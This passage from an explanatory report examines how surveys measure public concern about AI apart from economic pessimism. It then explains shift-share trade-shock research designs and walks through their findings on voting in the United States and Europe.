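The list nearly doubled the economy's share, largely because people who would otherwise have had no answer picked something familiar. AI got only a small share even when it was listed. Puck (2026) included it among 16 issues in a July poll of voters, and 2% made it their first choice and 4% their first or second, compared with 29% and 45% for cost of living. In Gallup (2026), a telephone survey of 1,200 adults on July 1–19, respondents named the country's most important problem without a list. Fewer than 0.5% named the advancement of computers and technology, the closest category to AI, and the share never went above 1% in the first seven months of the year.

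The Economist/YouGov polls seem to offer another, weaker comparison of formats. In the Economist/YouGov (2026) poll of October 2–5, 1,381 registered voters named their most important issue in an open question. The poll of November 9–11 put a "most important issue" question to 1,685 citizens, with no sign that it was open-ended. The midterms fell between the two polls, and the second sample included people who are not registered to vote. Any difference in the answers could therefore come from the election, the sample or the format, whereas Pew's two halves answered in the same week and the people in them differed only by chance.

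The results of open questions also depend on how the answers are sorted. WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* counts only exact words, and found that between 6.1% and 7.5% of Americans named "inflation" in each wave of its survey. It notes that broader categories, like Gallup's, can produce higher percentages. An answer like "my son can't find work because of computers" could be counted under jobs, technology or the economy. Still, only a limited number of complaints about AI can be counted under other categories. Only 1% of Pew's open answers were about jobs, so even if all of those people had AI in mind, the total for AI would be about 3%.

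The half of Pew's sample that chose from the list also rated several economic issues. When asked directly about the role of AI in the economy, 49% were "very concerned" and another 31% were somewhat concerned, but at most 3% of the same people had written in an issue that could have been AI.

These results are compatible because one question measures position and the other salience. Most people who are very concerned about AI are also concerned about something that costs them money every week. In the same survey, 69% were very concerned about the cost of healthcare, 66% about the price of food and consumer goods and 64% about housing. When respondents can name only one issue, they usually choose something other than AI. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026) describes inflation as the public's leading issue for four years running.

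The lack of a clear party divide on AI may also keep its salience low. When Pew asked people which party they agreed with on AI policy, 51% chose neither, compared with 25% on the economy. Voters have little reason to ask candidates about AI if they can't tell the parties apart on it, so the 2% could rise quickly if one party took a clear side.

### Whether concern about AI follows the economy

One way to separate grievances about AI from general economic discontent is to check whether they move together over time. The table compares Pew's measure of concern about AI with the average share of Americans who called the economy "poor" in Gallup's monthly surveys.

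| Year | More concerned than excited about AI | Economy "poor" |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2021 | 37% | 32% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% |
| 2023 | 52% | 45% |
| 2024 | 51% | 44% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% |
| 2026 (economy: January–July) | 52% | 43% |

In 2022, the share who called the economy poor rose by 14 points, while concern about AI rose by one point. The next year, views of the economy barely changed, and concern about AI rose by 14 points. ChatGPT's arrival is the obvious explanation. Ratings of the economy improved in 2025 and worsened in 2026, while concern about AI hardly moved. A one-year delay in the effect of economic gloom doesn't fit this pattern well either, because the better ratings of 2025 should then have lowered concern in 2026.

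In the Bentley-Gallup survey, by contrast, views of AI and the economy moved together. The share of people who see more harm than good in AI was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, while the share calling the economy poor was 45%, 38% and 43%. Three data points are little evidence, but people's general mood may affect their judgment of AI's overall harm more than their answers about how AI in daily life makes them feel.

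A single economic rating also hides changes in what people are unhappy about. Daniller and colleagues report that the share very concerned about people being unable to find work rose from 31% in January 2024 to 44% in July 2026, while the share very concerned about the price of food and consumer goods fell from 72% to 66%. Expectations that AI will cut jobs also rose. Anyone who adjusts only for overall ratings of the economy will miss this shift from prices toward jobs, and may attribute to AI worry that a frozen job market caused.

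Monthly data would allow a sharper test. After US military action against Iran, the share of people very concerned about gasoline prices rose from 34% in January 2026 to 56% in July, and Gallup's "poor" rating of the economy rose from 37% in January to 49% in May. AI had nothing to do with that shock. If concern about AI had risen in the spring and eased as economic ratings recovered a little in the summer, that would suggest general discontent was contributing to it. The Axios-CivicScience index, which is due out monthly, began too late to cover that episode but could cover the next one.

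### Asking about several grievances at once

A survey can also compare AI with other things people blame. Suppose one person is very worried about trade, immigration, crime and AI, and another is very worried about AI alone. A poll that asks only about AI gives them the same score. If the poll asks about all four, a researcher can subtract each person's average worry about the other three from their worry about AI. The first person then scores zero, and the second scores high.

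Pew's respondents distinguished between issues, since only 18% were very concerned about the stock market. Democrats in the July survey were more concerned than Republicans about most of the economic issues, but the gap was smaller on AI than on unemployment or the costs of healthcare, housing and food. Comparing AI only with issues that worry Democrats more would therefore make Republicans look more specifically worried about AI than they are. Including immigration, which tends to worry Republicans more, helps to balance the comparison.

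Distrust can also link people's answers to questions on seemingly different topics. CBS News found that two-thirds of Americans doubt that government policy will make sure AI is used appropriately, and that these people are especially likely to expect AI to eliminate jobs. Some of them may have reached that doubt by thinking hard about AI policy, while others may doubt that the government will do anything right.

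A factor model handles this more systematically. It assumes that a few hidden traits explain why answers to different questions go together. Here there would be two, general pessimism, which affects every answer, and concern about AI, which affects only the answers about AI:

answer = (a × general pessimism) + (b × concern about AI) + everything else

Each question has its own a and b, and b is zero for questions that aren't about AI. Assume that every answer and trait is scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and that the two traits are unrelated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.7 for a question on inflation, 0.5 for one on AI and jobs, and 0.3 for one on AI and surveillance, and that b is 0.6 for both AI questions.

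The model then predicts how strongly the answers correlate. For inflation and AI jobs, the correlation should be 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, entirely because of pessimism. For the two AI questions, pessimism contributes only 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and concern about AI adds 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, for a total of 0.51. In practice, researchers observe the correlations and solve for each a and b, which requires at least three questions of each kind. In the example, general pessimism would account for 25% of the variation in answers about AI and jobs (0.5 squared), concern about AI for 36% and everything else for 39%.

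The researcher chooses the names of the traits. "General pessimism" is whatever the questions have in common, which could include dislike of the president or a habit of agreeing with every alarming statement. The model also describes only which answers go together, not what causes them. If fear of AI has made people gloomy about inflation and jobs as well, the model will count some of that fear as general pessimism.

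### When controlling for pessimism removes too much

The most common tool is a regression that holds people's view of the economy constant, and it has the same weakness. The table shows an invented survey of 1,000 people, half of whom fear AI. It gives the share of each group that supports strict limits on AI, with the number of people in brackets.

| | Not pessimistic about the economy | Pessimistic |
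|---|---:|---:|
| Does not fear AI | 20% (350) | 40% (150) |
| Fears AI | 30% (150) | 50% (350) |

Of the people who fear AI, 44% support limits, against 26% of those who don't, a difference of 18 points. But the fearful are also more often pessimistic (70% against 30%), so a careful researcher would adjust for that. Within each column, fear adds 10 points. The regression is

support = 20 + (10 × fears AI) + (20 × pessimistic)

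and the researcher would report that fear of AI adds 10 points, not 18.

That is correct if pessimism came first. In that case, some people's existing pessimism made them both fear AI and want limits on many things, and the extra 8 points should be attributed to the economy.

Now suppose that fear came first. A designer sees what image generators can do, decides that her career is finished and tells a pollster that the economy is in bad shape. If fear raises the share of pessimists by 40 percentage points and pessimism adds 20 points of support, then fear adds another 0.4 × 20 = 8 points through pessimism. The full effect is 18 points, and adjusting for pessimism removes 8 points that AI caused, an error statisticians call overcontrol.

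Both stories produce the same numbers in the table, so more data of the same kind can't show which is right. If influence runs both ways and no other factor confounds the result, the answer lies between 10 and 18. Forecasts depend on which story is right. In the example, 35% of the whole sample support limits. If everyone stopped fearing AI, support would fall to 30% in the first story and 26% in the second.

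The definition of AI-specific concern requires economic conditions to stay the same, but allows people's opinions of them to change. So the designer's gloom about the economy counts as part of her reaction to AI if changing her mind about image generators would lift it. Adjusting for local unemployment or prices is therefore safer than adjusting for how people feel about the economy, although AI could eventually affect local unemployment too.

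Another option is to adjust only for the kinds of economic discontent that AI can't plausibly cause. Concern about gasoline prices is a good candidate, because oil markets and war cause most of the changes in them. Concern about electricity prices is a bad choice, because data centers use a lot of power and many people blame them for higher bills. In July 2026, 54% of Pew's respondents were very concerned about the price of electricity, and nobody knows how much of that concern was a grievance about AI.

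### Following the same people

A panel survey interviews the same people repeatedly, so researchers can check whether concern about AI rises after someone's view of the economy worsens, and whether the reverse happens. Comparing people's answers with their own earlier ones also removes the effect of stable traits, such as a gloomy temperament.

The data for this partly exist. Pew draws its respondents from a standing panel of Americans, and Daniller and colleagues used panelists' November 2025 answers to sort them into political groups for the July 2026 survey. The June survey about AI drew on the same panel. But a panel can't separate the effects of two events that happen between the same two interviews. If someone loses a job and starts reading about AI in the same month, their answers will look the same whichever one changed their mind. Small changes in survey answers are also often noise,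 which makes real links look weaker than they are.

Few published studies estimate how closely concern about AI follows views of the economy. One of them, a survey by the Economic Innovation Group, found that pessimistic workers were much more likely than others to see AI as a threat to jobs. But the think tank interviewed each worker only once, so either of the explanations above could account for the gap.

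Question order could distort estimates like these. In the published tables of the October Economist/YouGov poll, the questions on AI's pace and regulation come immediately before those on the state of the economy. If people answered in that order, thinking about AI may have made some of their answers about the economy more negative, and views on the two subjects would look more closely related than they are. Randomizing the order would be an easy fix.

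Party loyalty is a bigger problem. In Pew's July survey, 41% of Republicans and people who lean Republican rated the economy excellent or good, compared with 10% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in September. A Democrat who is gloomy about both may simply dislike a Republican government. Researchers can compare people within each party, but party may shape views of AI for reasons unrelated to the economy. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax," according to ABC News, and some Republicans may play down the risks because he does.

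## How trade-shock studies isolate one economic cause

Researchers have trouble separating fear of AI from pessimism about the economy in surveys because each can increase the other. Economists who study trade address a similar problem by finding a shock that began outside the country and comparing the regions it hit hardest with the rest. The best-known example is the surge in US imports from China after 1990. Because it came long before chatbots, its political effects show what job losses can do to voters without AI.

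*The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) set the pattern for this research. Between 1991 and 2007, annual US imports from China rose from $26 billion to $330 billion after adjusting for inflation, while the share of working-age Americans with manufacturing jobs fell from 12.6% to 8.4%. These trends alone don't show that imports caused the decline, since factories were also automating. So the economists asked whether manufacturing shrank more in the places where Chinese competition grew most. Political scientists later used the same method with votes as the outcome.

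### Why comparing regions is not enough

Comparing places that lost jobs to imports with places that did not would not isolate the effect of imports, because the two groups were different to begin with. In 1990, manufacturing made up 27% of hours worked in the most industrial third of local labor markets and 12% in the least industrial third. In *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science* (2025), the Stanford political scientist Peter Kyungtae Park explains why this is a problem for studies of voting. Regions with different industries also tend to differ in their population, economic interests and history, and therefore in their politics.

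Studying changes in votes, rather than votes in a single year, removes differences between places that stay constant, but not differences in trend. Suppose furniture towns have few college graduates, and voters without degrees are moving right across the country because of immigration or religion. Those towns would swing right even without Chinese imports, and a researcher making a simple comparison would attribute the whole swing to trade.

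Imports also respond to conditions at home. In a housing boom, Americans buy more furniture, both imported and domestic, so imports and American furniture jobs rise together and imports look harmless. If American furniture makers fall behind for reasons unrelated to imports, imports rise to fill the gap, and people may blame them for a decline they didn't start.

### Measuring a region's exposure

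Nobody records how much Chinese competition each town faces, so researchers estimate it with a shift-share design, which combines national changes in each industry (the shifts) with each region's industry mix (the shares). The formula is

X_i = Σ_j w_ij D_j

In the China study, i is one of 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people both live and work, and j is one of 397 manufacturing industries. The share w_ij is the fraction of region i's workers employed in industry j at the start of the period. The shift D_j is the rise in US imports from China in industry j, divided by the number of American workers in that industry. Σ_j means the sum over all industries, and the total, X_i, is the region's exposure in dollars of new imports per worker.

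An invented country has two regions and two manufacturing industries. Region A has 20% of its workers in furniture and 10% in electronics. Region B has 5% in each. Imports from China rise by $5,000 per furniture worker and $2,000 per electronics worker.

Region A: (0.20 × $5,000) + (0.10 × $2,000) = $1,200

Region B: (0.05 × $5,000) + (0.05 × $2,000) = $350

The $1,200 measures how much new competition region A's workers face, not the value of the furniture that ships unloaded there. Imports go to shops and warehouses everywhere. Replacing imports with software in the calculation would give a measure of exposure to AI.

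In the median commuting zone, imports from China per worker rose by $890 in the 1990s and at a rate of $2,110 per decade between 2000 and 2007. Among the 40 largest zones, San Jose and Providence were the most exposed, and Washington, New Orleans and Orlando the least. San Jose is the center of Silicon Valley, so high exposure to Chinese imports was not limited to struggling factory towns.

The last step is to regress each region's outcome on its exposure and on other traits, such as education. Autor and colleagues estimated that each extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade lowered the share of working-age people in manufacturing jobs by 0.596 percentage points. By that estimate, region A's share would fall by about half a point more than region B's, because region A has $850 more exposure.

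### Using other countries' imports as an instrument

To deal with the housing-boom problem, the study uses an instrument, a variable that moves the suspected cause but affects the outcome only through that cause. The instrument keeps the same formula but replaces US imports with the growth of Chinese imports in eight other rich countries: Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. It also uses employment shares from ten years earlier, in case workers had already begun leaving industries where Chinese competition was expected.

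In the example, suppose the other countries' imports of Chinese goods rose by $4,000 per American furniture worker and $1,000 per American electronics worker, and that the two regions had the same industry mix ten years earlier. Region A's value is then (0.20 × $4,000) + (0.10 × $1,000) = $900, and region B's is $250. If an American housing boom had inflated the $5,000 figure for furniture, it would not have affected the $4,000 figure, because Germans and Australians don't buy more furniture when Americans build more houses.

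The researchers first predict each region's actual exposure from the instrument, then relate job losses to only the predicted part. With the instrument, $1,000 of imports per worker was associated with a fall of 0.596 percentage points in the manufacturing share, compared with only 0.171 without it. Autor and colleagues attribute about a quarter of that gap to errors in measuring local employment and the rest to American demand, which had been raising both imports and jobs.

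The instrument fails if something other than China's rise affected all the rich countries at once. Many of them had housing booms in the 2000s, and shoppers everywhere wanted new electronics. The estimate was −0.60 with all industries included. It changed to −0.57 without steel, flat glass and cement, to −0.68 without computers, and to −0.51 without clothing, footwear and textiles, so none of these groups alone accounts for the result.

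Automation is harder to separate from trade. If new machines were weakening labor-intensive industries in every rich country, Chinese imports might have risen because those industries were already declining. Autor and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out. But when they adjusted for the share of local workers in routine occupations, which computers can most easily take over, the import estimate stayed about the same size. They also argue that China's own growth was an obvious cause of the rise in imports, since its manufacturing productivity grew 8% a year between 1998 and 2007, about twice the American rate.

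Even with a good instrument, furniture towns still differ from software towns. Econometricians have since developed two separate arguments for why the estimate can still be right, and at least one must hold in any given study.

### The argument from industry shares

One argument is that regions' industry mix provides a fair comparison. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift (2020), in *Bartik Instruments* (named for the economist Timothy Bartik, whose 1991 book popularized the technique), showed that researchers who use the method typically rely on this argument, whether or not they say so. It requires each industry share to be unrelated to any other cause of the outcome. For example, it assumes that regions with many furniture workers and regions with few would have followed the same path if Chinese imports had not grown.

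For each industry, trade-shock studies assume that places with more and less employment in it would have followed parallel trends without the import shock. Difference-in-differences studies of AI make the same assumption about more and less exposed jobs. The shift-share estimate pools the comparisons for all industries, and the import figures affect only the weight each one gets.

A region's furniture share measures its exposure to everything that affects the furniture industry, including housing slumps, new cutting machines and changes in taste. Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments*, call such shares "generic". They note that a leading study of industrial robots uses essentially the same shares as the China study to measure exposure to a different cause. If both studies relied on the shares to isolate their cause, the shares would have to be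 unrelated to robots in the China study and unrelated to trade in the robot study. They conclude that this argument is not plausible for either study.

Shares chosen to fit the research question isolate a single cause better. Mohnen (2024), one of the guide's examples, studied whether young people's careers suffer when older workers delay retirement. For his shares, he used the age distribution of each region's residents over 45, which predicts how many will soon retire and is less likely to be related to other shocks affecting young people.

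Rotemberg weights measure how much an estimate depends on each industry. Each industry's share can serve as an instrument and give its own estimate, and the overall estimate is an average of these, using weights that add up to one. Suppose furniture alone gives −0.8 with a weight of 0.7, and electronics alone gives −0.2 with a weight of 0.3. The overall estimate is then −0.62. If a housing slump caused half of the furniture effect, the corrected estimate is −0.34. Halving the electronics effect instead would give −0.59. A researcher therefore has to defend the furniture comparison most carefully.

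The weights can also be negative, which can make the average meaningless if the effect of imports differs between industries. For example, weights of 1.5 and −0.5 on estimates of −0.2 and −0.8 give an overall effect of +0.1, even though imports did harm in both industries.

In David Card's study of immigrants' wages, the weights help show which countries' immigrant shares most need checking. As Borusyak and colleagues recount, Mexico carried half the weight in the estimate for workers with a high-school education. The share of Mexican immigrants in a city in 1980 did not predict the wage gap between immigrants and natives in 1980 or 1990 but did in 2000, as expected if later immigration caused the gap. Among college graduates, the Philippines carried the most weight, at 15%, and the Filipino share predicted the wage gap in all three years, which suggests that something else about those cities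 affected it.

If every share is a valid instrument, and imports do the same damage in every industry, the separate estimates should roughly agree. The China study failed the overidentification test, a formal version of this check. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues concluded that its industry shares were implausible instruments.

### The argument from many independent shocks

The other argument accepts that furniture towns are different and relies instead on the import shocks being as good as random. *Shift-Share Designs* (Adão, Kolesár and Morales, 2018) and *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2018) developed it at about the same time. If a lottery decided which Chinese industries became more productive, some winners would compete with American industries in conservative regions and others with industries in liberal ones. Over hundreds of draws these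 differences would average out, leaving the exposed regions with no particular political leaning, but with only two draws the regions might all lean the same way.

The lottery need not be literal. The shocks just have to be unrelated to whatever else was happening in the regions where each industry is concentrated. Borusyak and colleagues proved that the regional estimate is numerically identical to one that treats industries, rather than regions, as the observations. To see how the conversion works, suppose manufacturing's share falls by 3 points in region A and 1 point in region B. Weighting the two regions by their furniture shares gives an average fall of

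((0.20 × 3) + (0.05 × 1)) / 0.25 = 2.6 points

for furniture, and the same sum for electronics gives 2.3. Furniture had the bigger import shock, and the places that make furniture lost slightly more. The design asks whether that pattern holds across all 397 industries.

This approach works only if there are many shocks and none of them dominates. The effective number of shocks measures this as 1 / Σ_j s_j², where s_j is industry j's share of the total weight. In the example, furniture averages 12.5% of employment and electronics 7.5%, so their weights are 0.625 and 0.375 and the effective number is about 1.9, too few for any study to rely on.

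The China study has 794 shocks, one for each industry in each of two periods, and an effective number of 191.6. Related industries tend to have similar shocks, and grouping them reduces the effective number to 58.4. In simulations by Borusyak and colleagues, the method worked reasonably well with an effective number of about 20. But if services count as one more industry with a shock of zero, the effective number falls to 3.5, because services employ most people.

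Assigning a zero shock to workers outside manufacturing causes a further problem. Region A has 30% of its workers in manufacturing and region B has 10%. If the lottery gave both industries the same $3,000 shock, region A's exposure would be $900 and region B's $300. This gap comes entirely from A's larger manufacturing share, not from the lottery. Since manufacturing regions were declining for many reasons, the researcher has to adjust for each region's total manufacturing share, so that the remaining differences in exposure come only from what the factories make.

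Autor and colleagues adjusted for the manufacturing share, but they measured it ten years later than the industry shares and did not let its effect differ between the 1990s and the 2000s. Borusyak and colleagues redid the estimate with stricter adjustments.

| Adjustment for manufacturing | Effect of $1,000 of imports per worker (points) | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|
| As in the original study | −0.596 | 0.114 |
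| Share measured in the same year as the industry shares | −0.489 | 0.100 |
| The same, with a separate effect in each period | −0.267 | 0.099 |
| Shares of ten manufacturing sectors, separately in each period | −0.252 | 0.136 |

Most of the drop comes from separating the periods. After 2000, imports from China grew faster and American manufacturing declined faster. The original estimate attributed the whole acceleration to China, while the third row controls for anything else that hit factories in general after 2000, such as faster automation. The effect remains, but at less than half its original size, and in the last row the margin of error just reaches zero. The original study got the direction of the effect right, but the size depends heavily on what else the researcher controls for.

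### Why the usual margins of error are too small

A national slump in furniture hits furniture towns in different states, so those towns are not independent pieces of evidence. Researchers usually allow for links between neighboring places by grouping regions by state, but this misses links between distant places with the same industries.

Adão and colleagues used a placebo test to measure how often standard methods find an effect where none exists. They kept the real industry shares and the real changes in jobs and wages in the 722 commuting zones between 2000 and 2007, but replaced the import figures with random numbers, repeating this 30,000 times. Because the true effect was zero, a test at the usual 5% level should have found an effect in about 5% of the trials. The standard method, which groups regions by state, found one in 38% of trials for overall employment and 45% for manufacturing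 employment. A method that treats regions as independent found one in 56% of trials for manufacturing employment.

A researcher using ordinary methods could feed in meaningless data and report a significant result almost half the time. Adão and colleagues devised a correction that allows regions with similar industries to have related outcomes, wherever they are. Another solution is to run the regression with industries as the observations. The correction widened the China study's confidence intervals by 23% to 66%, but the effects remained statistically significant. It matters most for studies whose original results were barely significant.

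### Checks that every study can run

Whichever argument a study relies on, it can test for pre-trends, or differences that appeared before the shock. If imports caused the job losses, future imports should not predict earlier job losses. Autor and colleagues found that regions with high exposure after 1990 had gained manufacturing jobs relative to others in the 1970s and lost very slightly in the 1980s, with no significant difference over the two decades together. When Borusyak and colleagues used their stricter adjustments, the link between import exposure and job losses two decades earlier was −0.028, a tenth of the main effect and well within the margin of error.

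The 1970s result shows that the regions already differed before China's rise. But that difference runs in the wrong direction to explain the later losses, and a slow decline that began before 1990 should have shown up in the 1980s.

Researchers can run a similar check with a placebo outcome, something the shock could not have changed, such as the share of residents born abroad before it began. They test whether exposure appears to affect it. They can also test industries this way. Borusyak and colleagues found that the size of an industry's import shock was unrelated to its earlier wages, skill levels and investment in computers. In a voting study, the natural placebo is the result of an election held before imports rose.

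Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because a small sample can miss a real difference and a region can look ordinary until a new trend begins in the same year as the shock. For example, culture-war politics grew during the same years as Chinese imports, so tests on 1980s elections could not detect that trend.

The last check is instrument strength. The method divides the instrument's link with the outcome by its link with the cause, so a tiny flaw would become a large error if Chinese exports to Germany and Japan barely predicted Chinese exports to the United States. Suppose an unrelated trend adds 0.05 to the link with the outcome. The estimate is then off by about 0.06 if the link with the cause is 0.8, but by 1 if that link is 0.05. Researchers measure instrument strength with the F-statistic and usually want it above 10. The China study's F-statistic is well above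 that, even with the stricter adjustments.

### Few political scientists run them

Park searched political science journals and found 35 articles that used shift-share designs. Six appeared between 2015 and 2019, and 29 have appeared since. Sixteen were about trade, and most of those applied the China study's method to a new outcome or country. Only five of the 35 were about American politics.

Few of these articles tested the assumptions described above. Park reports that only a third of the articles published since 2021 acknowledged that shifts or shares might be related to other causes and cited the relevant methodological work. Elsewhere he says about half did, and in his list of articles he marks 10 of 26 as having done so. (He died in December 2025, and his advisors posted the manuscript unfinished.) Most of the articles that raised the issue only noted it, and only a few argued for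 their assumptions and ran diagnostic tests.

The trade articles on Park's list did worst. Only two of the 16 cite the newer methods, and both rely on the argument from industry shares, which Borusyak and colleagues consider implausible for the China study. Four of the 16 came out before 2020, when the methods were new or unpublished, so it is easy to excuse those four for not citing them. Park notes that relying on the wrong argument doesn't make a result false, but it does mean that readers can't tell from the article whether the result is right. One prominent finding about European voting weakened when he re-analyzed it.

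### What a valid estimate still omits

Even a study that passes every test compares regions with each other, so it cannot detect anything that affects all of them equally. Suppose each $1,000 of import exposure moves 2% of a region's voters to a populist party, and television reports about closed factories move another 3% in every region. The populists then gain 5.4 points in region A, which has $1,200 of exposure, and 3.7 points in region B, which has $350. Dividing the 1.7-point difference by the $850 difference in exposure correctly gives 2 points per $1,000. But a researcher who used that figure to calculate the total effect would get 2.4 points in A and 0.7 in B, missing the 3 points that the television reports added in each.

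Regional estimates miss the effects of trade that all regions share, which is a serious gap when studying politics. A voter in Orlando can worry about factories in Ohio, and such concern for the wider economy could make the true effect of trade much larger than the regional estimate. Cheaper goods could make it smaller, if lower prices in every region left voters happier with the government.

The same gap affects explanatory weight, the share of a change that a cause accounts for. To estimate how many jobs the country lost to Chinese imports, Autor and colleagues had to assume that the regional effect also held nationally. They reasoned that the United States imported far more from China than it sold there, so export jobs elsewhere did not make up the loss. On that assumption, Chinese imports explain 44% of the fall in manufacturing's share of the working-age population between 1990 and 2007.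 Counting only the import growth they attribute to China's own rise lowers the figure to 21%, or about 1.5 million jobs. Using the −0.267 estimate instead would reduce the 44% to about 20%, so even a quite precise regional estimate can leave this much doubt about the national total.

Regions also affect one another. If laid-off workers move from region A to region B, they may push down wages there, so B no longer shows what would have happened without the trade shock. Autor and colleagues found no significant migration out of exposed areas, so this was probably a minor problem for their job figures. Migration matters more in a voting study, because even a modest number of young people leaving a town can change its election results without anyone changing their mind.

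The estimates describe regions rather than individual voters. A larger populist vote in region A could come from furniture workers who lost their jobs, shopkeepers who lost customers, or retirees who disliked what was happening to the town. The estimates also don't measure what these voters believed, so a furniture worker who votes for a populist because she blames immigrants for her layoff adds as much to the estimated effect of trade as one who blames China.

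## What trade-shock studies found about voting

The China study showed that imports reduced factory employment in some American regions, although the estimated size of the loss depends on what else researchers adjust for. Economists and political scientists have also studied whether such losses changed votes in American and European elections.

### Republican gains in the United States

In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), Autor, Dorn and colleagues applied the method used for jobs to elections. They measured the rise in Chinese imports between 2002 and 2010 as a percentage of the US market for each industry's goods, weighted it by each commuting zone's industry mix, and used other rich countries' imports from China as the instrument. Because congressional districts often cut across commuting zones, the study divided the country into 3,772 pieces, each the overlap of one county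 and one district. It compared changes in election results across these pieces, adjusting for manufacturing employment, demographics, region and earlier presidential votes.

The last column of the table compares a place at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th.

| Outcome | Effect of one point of import growth (points) | Standard error | Gap between more and less exposed places (points) |
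|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Turnout, 2002–2010 | 5.27 | 1.94 | 2.6 |
| Republican share of House vote, 2002–2010 | −1.08 | 5.98 | −0.5 |
| Chance that a Republican wins the House seat, 2002–2010 | 24.08 | 12.07 | 11.8 |
| Republican share of presidential vote, 2000–2008 | 1.59 | 0.85 | 0.9 |
| Republican share of presidential vote, 2000–2016 | 1.71 | 0.90 | 1.0 |

Places more exposed to trade shocks became about 12 percentage points more likely to elect a Republican to the House, though the margin of error runs from almost zero to 23 points. The Republican share of the House vote did not rise. A party can win more seats without a larger average vote share if it gains votes in close districts. For example, if Republicans fall from 70% to 66% in one district and rise from 49% to 51% in another, their average share falls but they win an extra seat. Autor and colleagues found this pattern, with Republicans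 gaining vote share in the 179 competitive districts and losing it in safe ones, but none of those separate estimates is precise.

The Republican advantage in exposed districts appeared only in 2010, after most of the surge in imports was over. If voters were reacting directly to lost factory jobs, they should have shifted toward Republicans sooner. Voters may have needed candidates who could turn the losses into votes, and the 2010 midterms brought many conservatives from the Tea Party movement into Congress. The recession of 2008–2009 may also have hurt the same places in ways that adjusting for manufacturing does not capture.

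The direction of the shift depended on a place's racial and ethnic makeup. In counties where most voting-age residents were non-Hispanic whites, import exposure helped conservative Republicans. In the remaining counties, it raised the chance of electing a liberal Democrat by 21.5 percentage points between 2002 and 2016, and almost all of that gain came from a lower chance of electing a moderate Democrat. Only 281 of the 3,772 pieces fall into the second group, and the economists warn that splitting the data this way increases the risk of false positives. If the pattern is real, though, knowing that a region has lost jobs is not enough to predict whom its voters will support.

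The presidential results are easier to interpret because every county chooses between the same candidates, but they are only marginally significant. Their standard errors also don't account for links between distant places with the same industries. If correcting for those links widened the margins of error as much as it did in the China study, the presidential estimates would be far from significant.

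According to Autor and colleagues, Che and colleagues (2016) found instead that Democrats gained votes in counties more exposed to Chinese competition, and that this exposure seemed to hurt Republican presidential candidates between 1992 and 2008. Autor's team responds that the study covers an earlier period, mixes elections with and without a sitting president, and reports only one presidential estimate, which includes many adjustments.

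Baccini and Weymouth (2021), in *Gone For Good*, studied manufacturing layoffs rather than imports. They used a shift-share instrument with county and individual voting data from the 2008, 2012 and 2016 presidential elections, and found that white voters were more likely to back Republican challengers where layoffs were higher. They argue that losing factories threatens the dominant group's social status, so some white voters want candidates who will defend that status as well as bring back jobs.

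Their result can't be attributed to trade alone, because automation closes factories too. It may also reflect anger at whoever is in power. In a 2019 draft of *Gone For Good*, Baccini and Weymouth described the pattern as white voters turning against incumbents. The president was a Democrat in both 2012 and 2016, so voters punishing the governing party and voters moving to the right would both have voted Republican.

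### Nationalist voting in Europe

*The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (Colantone and Stanig, 2018) examined 76 parliamentary elections in 15 Western European countries between 1988 and 2007. It found that regions more exposed to Chinese imports gave more support to nationalist and radical-right parties and moved to the right overall.

In the working-paper version, *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (2017), Colantone and Stanig calculated the growth in Chinese imports per worker in 198 regions over the two years before each election, using Chinese exports to the United States as the instrument. They scored each party's nationalism with a database that codes the statements in party manifestos. They then gave each district both the score of the party its median voter chose and a vote-weighted average of party scores.

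The radical right's share was about 0.7 percentage points higher in a region at the 75th percentile of import growth than in one at the 25th. These parties averaged 5% of the vote, so the difference is not trivial. It remained when the two researchers allowed voting to change differently over time in regions with different histories, such as those with more immigrants or more low-skilled workers. But their basic design compares regions within the same election, not changes over time as in the American study. It therefore does not remove long-standing differences between regions, and depends more heavily on the instrument.

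Colantone and Stanig's *Global Competition and Brexit* (2018) found, according to Autor and colleagues, that British regions more exposed to trade with China voted more strongly to leave the European Union. Long-standing differences between regions are harder to account for in this case, because there was no recent referendum on membership whose results could be subtracted from the 2016 results.

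### Park's re-analysis of the European result

Park chose the European study to show what the newer shift-share methods require. He judged that the result had to rest on many comparable import shocks rather than on regions' industry mixes.

The unadjusted shocks were not comparable across countries. The instrument divides the growth in American imports from China by the number of workers in the same industry in each European country, and some of those industries are tiny. If American imports rise by $500 million in an industry with 100,000 German workers and 1,000 Finnish workers, the shock is $5,000 per worker in Germany and $500,000 per worker in Finland. The Finnish figure is a hundred times larger only because Finland has fewer workers in that industry. The American study avoids this problem because it compares countries with economies of similar size.

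Park set the shock to zero wherever an industry barely existed in a country, which affected 24% of the shocks. He then adjusted for the usual size of each industry's shock in each country and for each year, so that only unusual import growth counted. This left about a quarter of the original variation.

The table shows the estimated effect of import growth on the nationalism score of the party that the median voter chose.

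| | By district | By region | By region, with the required controls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Estimated effect | 0.765 | 0.646 | 3.636 |
| Standard error, usual method | 0.277 | 0.264 | 7.227 |
| Instrument strength (F-statistic), usual method | 1,528 | 174 | 1.8 |
| Standard error, industries as observations | – | 0.207 | 10.981 |
| Instrument strength, industries as observations | – | 67 | 0.13 |

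Grouping districts into regions makes little difference. Adding the controls makes the estimate more than five times larger, but the standard error grows by a much larger factor. The instrument also barely predicts imports once the controls are included, with an F-statistic far below the usual minimum of 10. Even taking the smaller standard error at face value, the confidence interval runs from about −11 to 18, which includes zero, the original estimate and effects far too large to be plausible. For the vote-weighted nationalism score, the estimate falls from 0.317 to −0.735, again with a very large standard error.

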